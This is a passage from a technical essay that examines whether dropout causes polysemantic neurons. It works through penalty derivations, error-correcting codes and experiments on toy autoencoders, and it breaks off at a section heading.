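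Spreading a feature over three neurons therefore helps only if the next layer can still detect the feature when some of them are dropped. A readout that needs just one of the three to be active misses the feature less often than a readout of a single neuron, but one that needs all three misses it more often. Accepting any one of the three doesn't let dropout cause false positives, because dropout silences neurons but never activates them.

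Most layers read the previous one through a weighted sum, which falls between these extremes. Let each of the k neurons supply 1/k of the output, and scale up the surviving neurons by 1/(1 − p) during training so that the output is right on average. (This is equivalent to scaling the weights down afterwards.) If the correct output is 1, the expected squared error is p/((1 − p)k). For p = 0.5:

| Neurons carrying the feature (k) | At least one survives | All survive | Expected squared error of a sum |
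|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

### Dropout as a penalty on heavily used neurons

The last column suggests that dropout acts like an extra term in the loss, and for simple networks this is exactly true. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, including one like the toy autoencoder but without its ReLU and biases. Call the sum of a neuron's squared weights its load, so that neuron k has load Σ_i W_ik². For uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the average loss under dropout equals the ordinary loss plus

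p/(1 − p) × Σ_k (load of neuron k)²

For a given total load, this sum is smallest when every neuron has the same load. Rotating all the encodings together doesn't change the ordinary loss of a linear autoencoder, so training can use a rotation to even out the loads. Mianjy and colleagues prove that a rotation that makes the loads equal always exists, and that every local minimum has equal loads however low the dropout rate is. With one feature and two neurons, for example, the two weights end up equal in size.

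However, equal loads don't always mean that each feature is spread out. With two equally important features and two neurons, giving each feature its own neuron puts a load of 1 on each neuron. Rotating the encodings by 45 degrees spreads each feature over both neurons but leaves the loads at 1, so the penalty doesn't change. Spreading lowers the penalty when some neurons would otherwise carry little load. For n features with encodings of length 1 in a layer of m neurons, the smallest possible value of the sum is n²/m, so the minimum penalty for two features is half as large with four neurons as with two.

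Dropout can also free up neurons by removing weak features. Suppose a network with two neurons has to reproduce feature 1 in full and feature 2 at a tenth of its strength. Without dropout, it represents both. With p = 0.5, Mianjy and colleagues' formula for the optimum gives feature 2 no weight and puts feature 1 on both neurons, with weights of about 0.58. The code is redundant, but neither neuron is polysemantic because both represent only feature 1.

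These results are for linear networks, but the penalty also has a nonlinear version. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, considered dropout on the last hidden layer of a network with any activation function, a single output and a squared-error loss. In this case, dropout adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of each neuron's squared contribution to the output, averaged over the training inputs. If k neurons make equal contributions that add up to 1, the sum of their squares is 1/k, so spreading the output over more neurons again lowers the penalty.

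To check the formula, Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using either dropout or the penalty added to the loss instead. Both reached similar test accuracy, over 88 percent, while a network with neither reached 79 percent. The penalty therefore accounts for most of dropout's effect in these networks, at least at the low learning rate they used.

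They also looked at the incoming weights, which determine what each neuron responds to. With dropout, these weights lined up along a few directions, forming groups of neurons that respond to nearly the same thing. This happened even when the network started from conditions where ordinary training leaves the weights close to their random initial values. This result is direct evidence that dropout creates redundancy, in this case by making near-copies of neurons.

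### Layers as noisy channels

Marshall and Kirchner reach a similar conclusion using information theory, treating a layer as a channel that passes a message to the next layer. Its capacity C is the most information it can transmit reliably. Dropout makes the layer resemble an erasure channel, in which each symbol either arrives intact or goes missing. Dropping neurons with probability p lowers the capacity to about C(1 − p).

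In an ordinary erasure channel, the receiver can identify the missing symbols, but a dropped neuron outputs zero, which may also be a legitimate activation. In the proof, Marshall and Kirchner avoid this ambiguity with a code that never uses zero. If a neuron can take 256 values, excluding zero reduces its capacity only from 8 bits to about 7.99. But a ReLU layer with sparse features outputs zero most of the time, and the next layer often can't distinguish an inactive neuron from a dropped one. Redundancy helps distinguish them. If two of a feature's three neurons are active and the third is at zero, the third was probably dropped.

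The losses accumulate with depth. If each layer simply passes on what it receives, every round of dropout removes a fraction p of what is left, and after N layers the remaining information is

C(1 − p)^N

If each layer can instead repair the message before passing it on, the losses don't accumulate, and the network can carry C(1 − p) through any number of layers. With p = 0.1 and ten layers, it can carry about 0.35C without error correction and 0.9C with it. But the message has to be smaller than the full capacity from the start, because redundancy uses some of that capacity.

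The 0.9C figure is a theoretical limit for long, well-designed codes, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one. Copying every feature onto a second neuron would use half the capacity, so a code close to the limit must add less redundancy than copying does. Marshall and Kirchner tested whether a network can learn any error correction. They trained a very deep network to preserve part of its input despite dropout, and estimated how much information about the input each layer retained. The network learned to protect that information. A comparison network without this training served as a baseline for how unprotected information fares. The experiment supports their modest conclusion that networks can learn error-correcting schemes in some settings.

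The argument that redundancy leads to polysemantic neurons depends on how the paper classifies codes. Alongside monosemantic codes and superposition, it defines a polysemantic code as one in which a feature involves several neurons and a neuron involves several features. These two properties can occur separately. Dropout favours features that occupy several neurons, whereas "polysemantic" usually means only that a neuron serves several features. The classification has no category for a code that gives each feature several neurons of its own, so the two properties seem to go together.

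### Redundancy in the spectrum of activations

Marshall and Kirchner used the eigenspectrum of a layer's activations to measure redundancy in trained networks. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most across inputs, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The eigenspectrum lists these variances in decreasing order.

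If two neurons vary independently, each with variance 1, the spectrum is 1, 1. If one is an exact copy of the other, the spectrum is 2, 0, because all the variation lies along the diagonal. A spectrum that falls quickly therefore means a few directions account for most of the variation in the layer's activity, and some neurons can be predicted from others.

In many networks, the variance of the i-th component is roughly proportional to i^α, where α is negative. At α = −1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = −2 it has a hundredth. When the variance falls faster, the layer carries less of the information its neurons could carry. For normally distributed components measured to a fixed precision, the tenth carries about 1.7 bits less than the first at α = −1 and 3.3 bits less at α = −2.

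They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with new layers to make a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a noisy code and reconstructs them. They trained it on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and estimated α for each layer by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the variances, using components 10 to 50.

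Spectra fell more steeply in networks with more dropout. The exponent also varied with depth, and in the later layers the spectra fell in steps instead of following a smooth power law. A single slope describes a stepped spectrum poorly, so the exponent estimates for those layers are less reliable.

These results are good evidence that dropout changes a layer's code in the direction the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that it spreads each feature over more neurons. The spectrum would also be steeper if the network stopped representing its weaker features, and according to the linear theory, dropout can make a network do this.

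The eigenspectrum also cannot show whether individual neurons are polysemantic, because rotating a layer's activations leaves it unchanged. A code with one neuron per feature has the same spectrum as that code rotated by 45 degrees. Marshall and Kirchner measured the redundancy of whole layers, but did not count how many neurons responded to unrelated features at different dropout rates.

They came closest to studying single neurons in an analysis of the language model GPT-2 XL. The analysis used an automated method in which one language model writes an explanation of a neuron and another tries to predict the neuron's activations from it. Explanations are scored on how well these predictions match the real activations. The scores for single neurons were fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through the network, and then rose again. But the analysis covered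 only one model, trained one way, so the scores are not evidence about the effect of dropout.

Later papers have nonetheless cited the work for the stronger claim. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) says the work showed that dropout induces polysemanticity through redundancy, though the paper's own experiments found that dropout reduces the number of features a network represents. *Polysemantic Dropout* similarly defines redundancy as spreading features across neurons and infers that this discourages monosemantic codes.

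### Whether mixed codes resist noise

Another, more general premise of the argument is that mixed codes withstand noise better than monosemantic ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, report the opposite for several kinds of noise. They compared three sets of features from a ResNet-18 trained without labels. The first set was the ordinary features, which were heavily mixed. The second came from training with an added constraint that activations can't be negative, which makes them sparser. The third came from passing the ordinary features through a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sparse combination of learned directions.

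They then froze each set and trained a linear classifier on it to recognise 100 kinds of object. In one test, they replaced 90 percent of the training labels with wrong ones. In another, they trained on correct labels but added strong random noise to the test images. The classifiers had the following accuracies, in percent.

| Features | No added noise | 90% wrong labels | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
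| Ordinary, mixed | 66.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1 | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| Non-negative training | 66.8 | 48.1 | 33.3 |

The less mixed features have a large advantage under label noise and a smaller one under image noise, which grows as the noise gets stronger. The comparison is between more and less mixed features, though, not between mixed and pure ones. The measure of monosemanticity is the share of the images activating a dimension that belong to its most common class. It was 1.0 for the ordinary features, 7.2 for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3 for non-negative training. These appear to be percentages, in which case even the best set was far from one class per dimension. The less mixed features were also sparser, so sparsity may explain some of the gain.

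Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in a version of the toy autoencoder with 40 features and 20 neurons, where the task was to identify the largest feature. Without noise, the network in superposition was right 58 percent of the time and the monosemantic one 50 percent. The network in superposition fell behind when 90 percent of the labels were wrong (26 percent against 31) and when the inputs were noisy (16 percent against 19). This tests superposition under noise, and a network in superposition has no spare neurons for the redundant code that dropout is supposed to produce.

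The noise is different as well. Wrong labels mislead the classifier during training but leave the features untouched, so the test mainly measures how easily the classifier overfits. Noise in an image enters before the neurons and reaches all of them together. Suppose k neurons carry the same feature, noise from the input adds an error of variance a that they all share, and each neuron adds an independent error of variance b. The average of the k neurons then has an error of variance

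a + b/k

More neurons reduce only the second part, which includes the effect of dropout because dropout removes neurons independently of one another. Image noise is largely in the first part, so a code could resist dropout well and image noise badly. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore count against any claim that mixed neurons are more robust in general, but not against the claim that dropout favours redundancy.

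The evidence conflicts even for image noise. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) describes experiments that directly controlled how strongly neurons preferred particular image classes. Reducing this selectivity made two image classifiers more robust to nearly all the tested corruptions, but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a particular network. A neuron with low class selectivity isn't necessarily polysemantic, since it may respond to a single feature, such as fur, that many classes share. Still, the experiments cast doubt on the claim that purer neurons always make networks more robust to noisy images.

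Redundancy doesn't seem to explain that gain in robustness. A follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), found that networks with less selective neurons tended to have higher-dimensional activity. In Marshall and Kirchner's analysis, however, more redundant codes have steeper spectra, meaning their activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions.

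The best support for the premise comes from neuroscience research on noise in neurons. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes for objects with several properties, such as shape and colour. Each neuron responds to one value of one property, such as red, in the pure code, and to a combination, such as red squares only, in the mixed code. They added independent random noise to every neuron. For the same total activity, the mixed code places the patterns for different objects further apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another. With K properties and neurons that each respond to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between the closest patterns, divided by the activity, is 2O/K. For two shapes and two colours, both codes need four neurons, and mixing doubles this ratio from 1 to 2. In many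 larger cases, Johnston and colleagues found that mixing reduced decoding errors by orders of magnitude.

Dropout changes this comparison because it can remove the only active neuron. In the mixed code for shape and colour, a red square activates a single neuron, so losing that neuron erases both properties. In the pure code, a red square activates the red neuron and the square neuron, so losing one leaves the other property readable. At p = 0.5, each code preserves one of the two properties on average, but the mixed code always keeps both or neither. To withstand dropout, the mixed code would have to spread each pattern over several neurons, which Johnston and colleagues note is possible without changing the distances between patterns. This kind of mixing differs from polysemanticity in the usual sense, because a neuron that responds only to red squares has one meaning, though a more specific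 one than "red" or "square".

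## Whether redundancy requires neurons to be shared

The argument that dropout causes polysemantic neurons has three steps:

1. Dropout rewards a redundant code.
2. A redundant code spreads each feature over several neurons.
3. When features spread over several neurons, each neuron carries several features.

The first step has good support. Zhang and Xu found near-copies of neurons, and *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) measured shared information directly in networks trained to compute logic gates with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Dropout increased the information that several hidden neurons held in common and reduced the network's reliance on information held by only one.

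The second step also holds, because dropout can erase a feature that affects only one neuron. The one exception is a feature that can be predicted from other features. If pictures with whiskers nearly always contain pointed ears, a later layer can infer the whiskers from the neuron for ears.

The third step doesn't follow. A network can give each feature two neurons of its own, so that every feature is spread out and every neuron is monosemantic. Marshall and Kirchner leave this arrangement out of their classification of codes. Still, sharing neurons might achieve redundancy better than copying them, and then dropout would favour sharing.

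### Protecting four features against one lost neuron

Suppose a layer has to store four features, each on (1) or off (0), and all four must be recoverable if any one neuron is lost. For now, suppose also that the next layer receives a signal showing which neuron is missing.

Copying every feature takes eight neurons, all monosemantic. A smaller code takes five. Four neurons hold one feature each, and the fifth is a parity neuron, which is on when an odd number of the features are on. If features 1, 3 and 4 are on, the five neurons have the values 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the third neuron goes missing, two of the remaining three feature neurons are on. The parity neuron is also on, which means that an odd number of features are on, so feature 3 must be on.

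The parity neuron depends on all four features, and to a researcher it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron. If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, more than 99 percent of the inputs that activate the parity neuron contain exactly one of the four features, so its top examples would fall into four unrelated groups.

A neuron that adds up the four features does the same job, and is easier for a network to learn because it needs only a weighted sum. In the example, its activation is 3, and subtracting the two features still visible leaves 1 for the missing one. This also works for features with graded values.

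Mixing therefore takes five neurons here instead of eight. But the code guarantees recovery only if a single neuron is dropped, and dropout often removes more than one. The probability that a given feature can't be recovered is p with one neuron per feature, p² with two copies, and p(1 − (1 − p)⁴) with the parity neuron, because recovery then needs all four of the other neurons.

| Dropout rate | One neuron each (4 neurons) | Parity neuron added (5 neurons) | Two copies each (8 neurons) |
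|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47% | 25% |

At a dropout rate of 0.1, one shared neuron provides most of the benefit of four extra copies. At 0.5 it provides almost none.

The saving also shrinks when the next layer has no signal showing which neuron is missing, as is normally the case. In the example, the neurons would read 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The total is odd when it should be even, so dropout must have silenced a neuron, but it could have been the second or the third. Copying still works, because a feature is on whenever either of its copies is. A mixed code can also work without the signal, but it needs more neurons. The Hamming code, a textbook error-correcting code, uses three parity neurons that each cover a different set of three features, for a total of seven neurons, one fewer than copying uses.

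Some kinds of mixing take more neurons than a pure code. In the framework of Johnston and colleagues, six properties with ten possible values each take 60 neurons in a pure code, 1,500 in a code for pairs of values, and a million in a fully mixed code. The mixed codes were more reliable for the same total activity, which matters in a brain because every spike uses energy. Dropout doesn't penalize activity, so this advantage doesn't carry over directly.

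### Too few neurons for the copies

Suppose that every feature has to affect k neurons. Monosemantic neurons can provide this only if there are at least kn of them, which gives three cases:

- **m is less than n.** There are too few neurons even for one per feature. Representing every feature already requires superposition, with or without dropout.
- **m is at least n but less than kn.** There are enough neurons for one per feature but not for k per feature. The features need kn places on m neurons, so at least one neuron must hold two features.
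- **m is at least kn.** Every feature can have k neurons of its own, and sharing is optional.

With 1,000 features and threefold redundancy, the middle case covers layers of 1,000 to 2,999 neurons. In a layer of 2,000, each neuron would have to represent 1.5 features on average.

In the middle case, neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, and each feature can still have the full capacity of 1 in the formula of Scherlis and colleagues. There are too few neurons for the copies, and a researcher who compared only n with m would miss this shortage.

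This count takes k as given, but the number of copies a network makes isn't fixed in advance. The loss function determines how much redundancy is worthwhile, so we need to look at what dropout adds to the loss.

### Deriving the dropout penalty

The calculation is shortest for a linear version of the toy autoencoder, x' = W^T W x, with one-hot inputs. Dropout multiplies the activation of neuron k by a random number d_k, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This number has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). When feature i is on, output j is

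x'_j = Σ_k d_k W_ik W_jk

Its average is W_i · W_j, the same as without dropout. Its variance is

p/(1 − p) × Σ_k W_ik² W_jk²

The expected squared error of an output is its squared error without dropout plus this variance. Adding up the variances for every output j and every input i gives the penalty

p/(1 − p) × Σ_k (Σ_i W_ik²)²

The inner sum is the load of neuron k, so this is the penalty on squared loads from the previous section. Mianjy and colleagues derive it for any inputs where the square of each feature averages 1 and the product of any two different features averages zero. One-hot inputs meet these conditions apart from a constant factor, so the two derivations agree.

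Expanding the square shows how the penalty treats spreading and sharing:

(Σ_i W_ik²)² = Σ_i W_ik⁴ + Σ_{i≠j} W_ik² W_jk²

The first part is noise in the output of the feature that is on, and spreading the feature over more neurons reduces it. The second is noise that leaks into the outputs of other features. This leakage is zero if every neuron is monosemantic and positive if features share any neurons.

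This explains why rotating two features on two neurons by 45 degrees leaves the penalty unchanged. The first part of the penalty falls from 2 to 1, and the second rises from 0 to 1.

### Two features on three neurons

A third neuron breaks the tie. Keep both encodings at length 1 and at right angles, so that the network makes no errors without dropout. If no neuron is shared, one feature has one neuron with a load of 1, and the other has two neurons with loads of 1/2. The sum of squared loads is

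1² + (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1.5

Now let the weights on neuron k be √(2/3) times the cosine and sine of 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

W_1 = (0.82, −0.41, −0.41)

W_2 = (0, 0.71, −0.71)

These encodings also have length 1 and are at right angles, but each neuron now has a load of 2/3, so the sum is

3 × (2/3)² = 4/3

The second and third neurons respond to both features. Some sharing is unavoidable once the loads are equal. If a feature had neurons of its own, their loads would have to add up to 1, but no whole number of loads of 2/3 adds up to 1.

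The lower bound of n²/m from Mianjy and colleagues confirms that 4/3 is the best possible value, since 2²/3 = 4/3. Training won't settle in the unshared arrangement, because every local minimum in this model has equal loads. In their simulations of linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden neurons, the loads quickly became equal, and faster with more dropout.

The advantage is small, however. Sharing reduces the penalty by 11 percent, and even this overstates the gain because a network can also reduce the penalty by shortening its encodings. With p = 0.5 and the best encoding lengths for each arrangement, the total loss is 0.83 without sharing and 0.80 with it, a difference of 4 percent.

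It also depends on the number of neurons. With four neurons, each feature can have two of its own with a load of 1/2 each. The sum of squared loads is then 1, which equals the lower bound of 2²/4. The same calculation for other widths gives:

| Neurons for two features | Lowest sum without sharing | Lowest sum with sharing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.8 |
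| 6 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.583 | 0.571 |

Sharing neurons helps only when they don't divide evenly among the features, and it matters less as the layer gets wider. For 100 equally strong features, the best unshared arrangement has a sum 12.5 percent above the minimum with 150 neurons and 0.2 percent above it with 1,050. Neurons rarely divide evenly among features of unequal strength, but with many neurons per feature the loads can be nearly equal.

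A tie doesn't make monosemantic neurons likely. With two features and four neurons, the best arrangements consist of two pairs of neurons, and rotating the weights within each pair changes neither the loss nor the penalty. The neurons are monosemantic only if both pairs align with the features, so a linear network that starts from random weights will almost always end up with mixed neurons. But in that case rotation causes the mixing, and it would do so without dropout too.

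### Losing more than one neuron

The same sum appears in mathematical work on frames, which are redundant sets of vectors. In *Frames, Graphs and Erasures*, Bodmann and Paulsen studied how well a frame preserves a signal when some of its coefficients go missing. Each coefficient corresponds to a neuron here. They prove that when one coefficient is missing, vectors of equal length minimise the average squared error. They do this by minimising the sum of the fourth powers of the vectors' lengths, which is the sum of squared loads, so their proof is an independent check on the equal-load result.

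They then consider two missing coefficients. For each possible pair, they take the largest error for any input of length 1. Applying their formula to two features on four neurons, with two copies of each feature, gives an error of 1 for the two pairs that remove both copies of a feature and 0.5 for the other four. If the neurons' weight vectors are spaced 45 degrees apart, the error is 0.85 for four pairs and 0.5 for the other two. The copies therefore have a lower average error across pairs (0.67 compared with 0.73) but a higher maximum error.

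The mixed code does better in the worst case, because losing two neurons never destroys a feature completely. Copying has the lower mean squared error on average, 0.50 against 0.57. However, dropout training minimises an average over inputs as well as lost neurons, and the two codes tie on that average.

This also shows how a mixed code could help a network with a more flexible readout. With the weight vectors spaced 45 degrees apart, any two surviving neurons are enough to recover both features if the next layer can adjust its readout to the neurons that survive. With two copies of each feature, a third of the possible double losses remove both copies of one feature, so it can't be recovered. The linear autoencoder can't exploit the mixed code's advantage because it uses the same readout weights whichever neurons survive.

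### ReLU neurons remove the small advantage

The arrangement that achieved 4/3 needs negative activations. When feature 1 is on, the second and third neurons each have an activation of −0.41, which a ReLU on the hidden layer would set to zero.

Suppose the three neurons can have any activations of zero or above, and the readout uses separate weights that reconstruct both features correctly on average. For example, each feature could have one neuron of its own, with the third neuron having activation 0.71 for either feature. The best readout of feature 1 then has weights 0.75, −0.25 and 0.35. Dropout adds noise of 1.5 times p/(1 − p), the same as when no neuron is shared. The noise can't be any lower, because of the geometry of vectors without negative entries. So a ReLU layer with a linear readout doesn't benefit from sharing in the smallest case where a linear network does.

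That readout needs its negative weight to subtract what the shared neuron adds for feature 2. This kind of cancellation makes neurons rely on each other, which dropout was originally meant to prevent. Dropout does not always prevent it, however. Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, showed that dropout can produce negative weights in ReLU networks on some simple data sets, even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs. They present this as a counterexample to the idea that dropout discourages such dependence.

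### A ReLU at the output can favour sharing or alignment

The result changes again when the ReLU is at the output, as in the network of Lecomte and colleagues. Two features can then share a neuron with opposite signs, because the ReLU removes the negative response. Under dropout, this can make sharing much better than copying.

With two features, four neurons and p = 0.5, giving each feature two neurons of its own leads to an expected squared error of 0.5 when only one feature is on. If both features use all four neurons, with weights of 1/2 for feature 1 and −1/2 for feature 2, the error falls to 0.25 because each feature now has four copies. Dropout can't make the wrong feature appear, because removing neurons never changes the sign of the total. The features cancel out when both are on, but if they are independent, sharing has the lower expected error whenever each is on less than a third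 of the time.

This advantage remains however wide the layer is, because opposite signs let both features use all the neurons, while separate copies give each feature only half. It is the clearest case in which redundancy does lead to sharing without a shortage of neurons. But it requires hidden neurons whose activations can be negative, and ReLU activations can't be.

The results are more complicated when the toy autoencoder has an output ReLU. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments on this model with dropout on its hidden layer. Without dropout, the model has no privileged basis, and the encodings of trained two-neuron networks pointed in all directions equally often. When features were on a fifth of the time, low dropout rates made the encodings avoid the neuron axes, and rates above about 50 percent made them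 line up with the axes. The effect was weak or absent when the features were dense.

The first of these effects fits the arithmetic above. Two features that use both neurons with opposite signs lie along a diagonal, away from the axes. When the network can also adjust the lengths of the encodings, this arrangement lowers the error by 47 percent at p = 0.1 but by only 9 percent at p = 0.9, so the benefit of avoiding the axes shrinks as dropout increases.

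It is harder to explain why features align with neurons at high dropout rates. A commenter on the post suggests that spreading a feature over more neurons exposes it to more damage, because a feature on k neurons escapes dropout with probability (1 − p)^k. *Superposition and Dropout* makes the same argument for a similar model. But this argument counts all disturbances equally, while squared error depends on their size, and disturbances are smaller when a feature is spread over more neurons. Suppose two neurons represent four features as two opposite-signed pairs at right angles, with one feature on at a time. The expected error is then the same at every angle between the pairs and the neurons' axes. The alignment must therefore depend on something this calculation leaves out, such as inputs with several features on or a larger number of features.

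Whatever its cause, the alignment is evidence against a general rule that dropout spreads features over neurons. It isn't evidence that dropout makes neurons monosemantic, because these networks had far more features than neurons. If four features align with two neurons, for example, each neuron still has two features.

### How a shortage returns

In the linear model, the lowest possible penalty is n²/m times p/(1 − p), which falls with every neuron added to the layer. Under dropout, then, a network can always use more neurons for redundancy, even when it already has more than the task needs.

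A network with too few neurons for all the feature copies it could use doesn't have to share neurons between features. It can make fewer copies, or stop representing its weaker features and use their neurons for the rest. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout reduced the number of features in their networks because redundancy used up capacity, so the networks stopped representing less essential features. Consistent with this, dropout had less effect on their wider networks. Removing features could also make neurons less mixed.

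We can therefore infer sharing from redundancy only under further conditions. A network that must keep all its features and needs k neurons for each must share neurons when m is less than kn. Opposite signs can make sharing worthwhile at any width, but only where neurons have negative activations. In a ReLU layer with several times as many neurons as features, copying can supply the redundancy, and the penalty on squared loads does not substantially favor mixing unrelated features.

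## What experiments with dropout and L1 penalties have measured

Dropout favors redundancy, but theory alone doesn't settle whether trained networks achieve it by copying features or by sharing neurons between features. An experiment could settle this by training layers with neurons to spare at several dropout rates and counting how many features each neuron responds to. None of the four main experiments on dropout did all of this. Three measured properties of a whole layer. The fourth, Plettscher's bachelor's thesis at the FernUniversität in Hagen, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined single neurons, but in networks that received their features in a heavily compressed form.

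| Experiment | Features and neurons | What it measured | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superposition and Dropout* | 5 features for 2 neurons, 20 for 5 | Lengths and angles of encodings | Fewer features packed in |
| Bereska and colleagues | A task with 12 data bits, 16 to 128 neurons | Effective number of features in the layer | Up to 50 percent fewer |
| Plettscher | 16 to 128 features, at least as many neurons, but only 5 or 10 inputs | Features per neuron | No consistent direction |
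| Marshall and Kirchner | An image network whose features are unknown | Redundancy of the layer | More redundancy |

### Dropout in the toy autoencoder

The simplest of these experiments, reported in the forum post *Superposition and Dropout*, adds dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder. The post gives results for five features in two neurons and for twenty features in five. Both networks have fewer neurons than features by design, so the results can show how dropout affects superposition, but not whether it makes neurons mix features when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

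Without dropout, the smaller network behaved as Elhage and colleagues had found, arranging all five features in a pentagon when the data were very sparse. With dropout, it still stored more features as the data became sparser, but it stored at most two features per neuron, one in the positive direction and one in the negative. Because it had only two neurons, it never represented more than four of the five features.

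A short calculation suggests that the pentagon fails because dropout makes the false reading between neighbours vary. Without dropout, this reading is always 0.31, and a fixed negative bias can remove it. For example, two neighbours might lie at 18 and −54 degrees from the first neuron's axis, with p = 0.5 and the surviving activations doubled to compensate. When one feature is on, the reading of the other is 1.12 if only the first neuron survives, 0.62 if both do, and zero or less otherwise. A bias large enough to remove 1.12 would also remove much of the real signal. Opposite-signed pairs on the neurons' axes avoid this problem because no feature produces a positive reading for another, whichever neurons dropout removes.

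Dropout also made the neurons less mixed in this case, though still polysemantic. In a pentagon, every neuron has a nonzero weight on at least four of the five features, whereas a neuron that holds an opposite-signed pair responds to only two.

The larger network gave a similar result for sparse features. The one exception was for dense features that differed in importance, where dropout led the network to give some of the less important features short encodings, which left more room for superposition. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

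The post's tentative explanation for the exception is that dropout makes the encodings unreliable, so the network relies more on its output biases, which dropout doesn't affect. A bias can supply a feature's average value. This mainly helps with dense features, because the average is 0.5 for a feature that is always on but close to zero for a sparse one. The encodings of the important features can then shrink, which reduces interference and makes it easier to add weak features. If every encoding shrinks to 0.7 of its length, for example, the dot products between them fall by about half.

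Dropout also made the reconstructions worse, so the networks might have stored fewer features simply because they had learned less. But in the post's experiments, a network trained without dropout until it only matched the performance of the one with dropout still showed much more superposition than that network. More training didn't close the performance gap, and a dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate performance and superposition.

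One of the post's measurements is less convincing. It estimates the number of dimensions per feature as

m / Σ_i |W_i|²

and finds that dropout raises this number except when the data are dense. But the estimate also rises when encodings get shorter. If the five encodings of a pentagon shrink to 0.8 of their length, it goes from 0.4 to 0.625, although the network still stores five features at the same angles. The pictures of the encodings are better evidence that dropout limits how many features fit.

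### Estimating the number of features from activity

Outside toy models, researchers don't know the encodings in advance. Bereska and colleagues therefore estimate the number of features from a layer's activity. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations and treat each direction it learns as a feature. Then they add up how strongly each feature is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. If a_i is the resulting share of feature i, the effective number of features is

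F = exp( −Σ_i a_i ln a_i )

The expression in the brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is largest when the shares are equal. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 70 percent of the activity and the others for 10 percent each, F is about 2.6.

Dividing by the number of neurons gives

ψ = F/m

With two neurons, the examples above give ψ = 2 and ψ = 1.3. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ greater than 1, because F is the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same distribution of activity without interference.

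F can fall without the network losing a feature, since it also falls when activity is spread less evenly across features. It contains no information about individual neurons, because rotating all the encodings together leaves each feature's share unchanged, as long as the sparse autoencoder still finds the features' directions.

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 neurons, where they could also calculate superposition directly from the weights. The estimates from activity correlated at 0.94 with the direct ones. But the estimates depend on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, which has an L1 penalty of its own. When that penalty was too weak, the sparse autoencoder split single features into several, so F kept growing as the sparse autoencoder got larger. When the penalty was too strong, it suppressed features altogether. Bereska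 and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured with the same settings, not as a literal count.

### Fewer effective features in wide layers too

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to networks trained with dropout. Each network received 12 bits in three groups of four, plus three inputs that selected one of the groups, and had to determine whether the selected group contained an odd number of ones. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9.

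Most of these networks had many more neurons than the task needs. If the selected group contains s ones, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. Each group therefore needs only four neurons, and large negative weights can keep them silent when the input selects a different group. That makes 12 neurons for the whole task. A layer of 128 neurons could hold ten copies of this solution, while a layer of 16 could hold one. Trained networks may find other solutions, but lack of room can't have been a serious problem in the widest layers.

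F fell steadily, by up to 50 percent, as the dropout rate rose. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that redundancy uses up capacity. They think the smaller effect in wide networks supports this, because those networks have more room for copies. But they didn't measure the redundancy, and they describe the finding as preliminary.

Accuracy fell along with F, so the networks may simply have learned less of the task. A network that solved two of the groups and guessed on the third would be right about 83 percent of the time and would need features for only two groups. This explanation also predicts the largest effect in narrow networks. At a dropout rate of 0.9, an average of 1.6 neurons survive in a layer of 16, and dropout removes the entire layer for about 19 percent of training examples. In a layer of 128, about 13 neurons survive.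 The effect of width therefore doesn't favour either explanation. A comparison between networks of equal accuracy would help, but the only such comparison is in the toy autoencoder, where neurons were scarce.

Dropout might also lower F without any competition for room. Zhang and Xu found that it made neurons form groups of near-copies. If neurons that responded slightly differently start to respond identically, a sparse autoencoder may find fewer directions in the layer. But this should happen at least as much in wide layers, where F fell least, so it's probably not the main reason F fell.

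### How many features each neuron responds to

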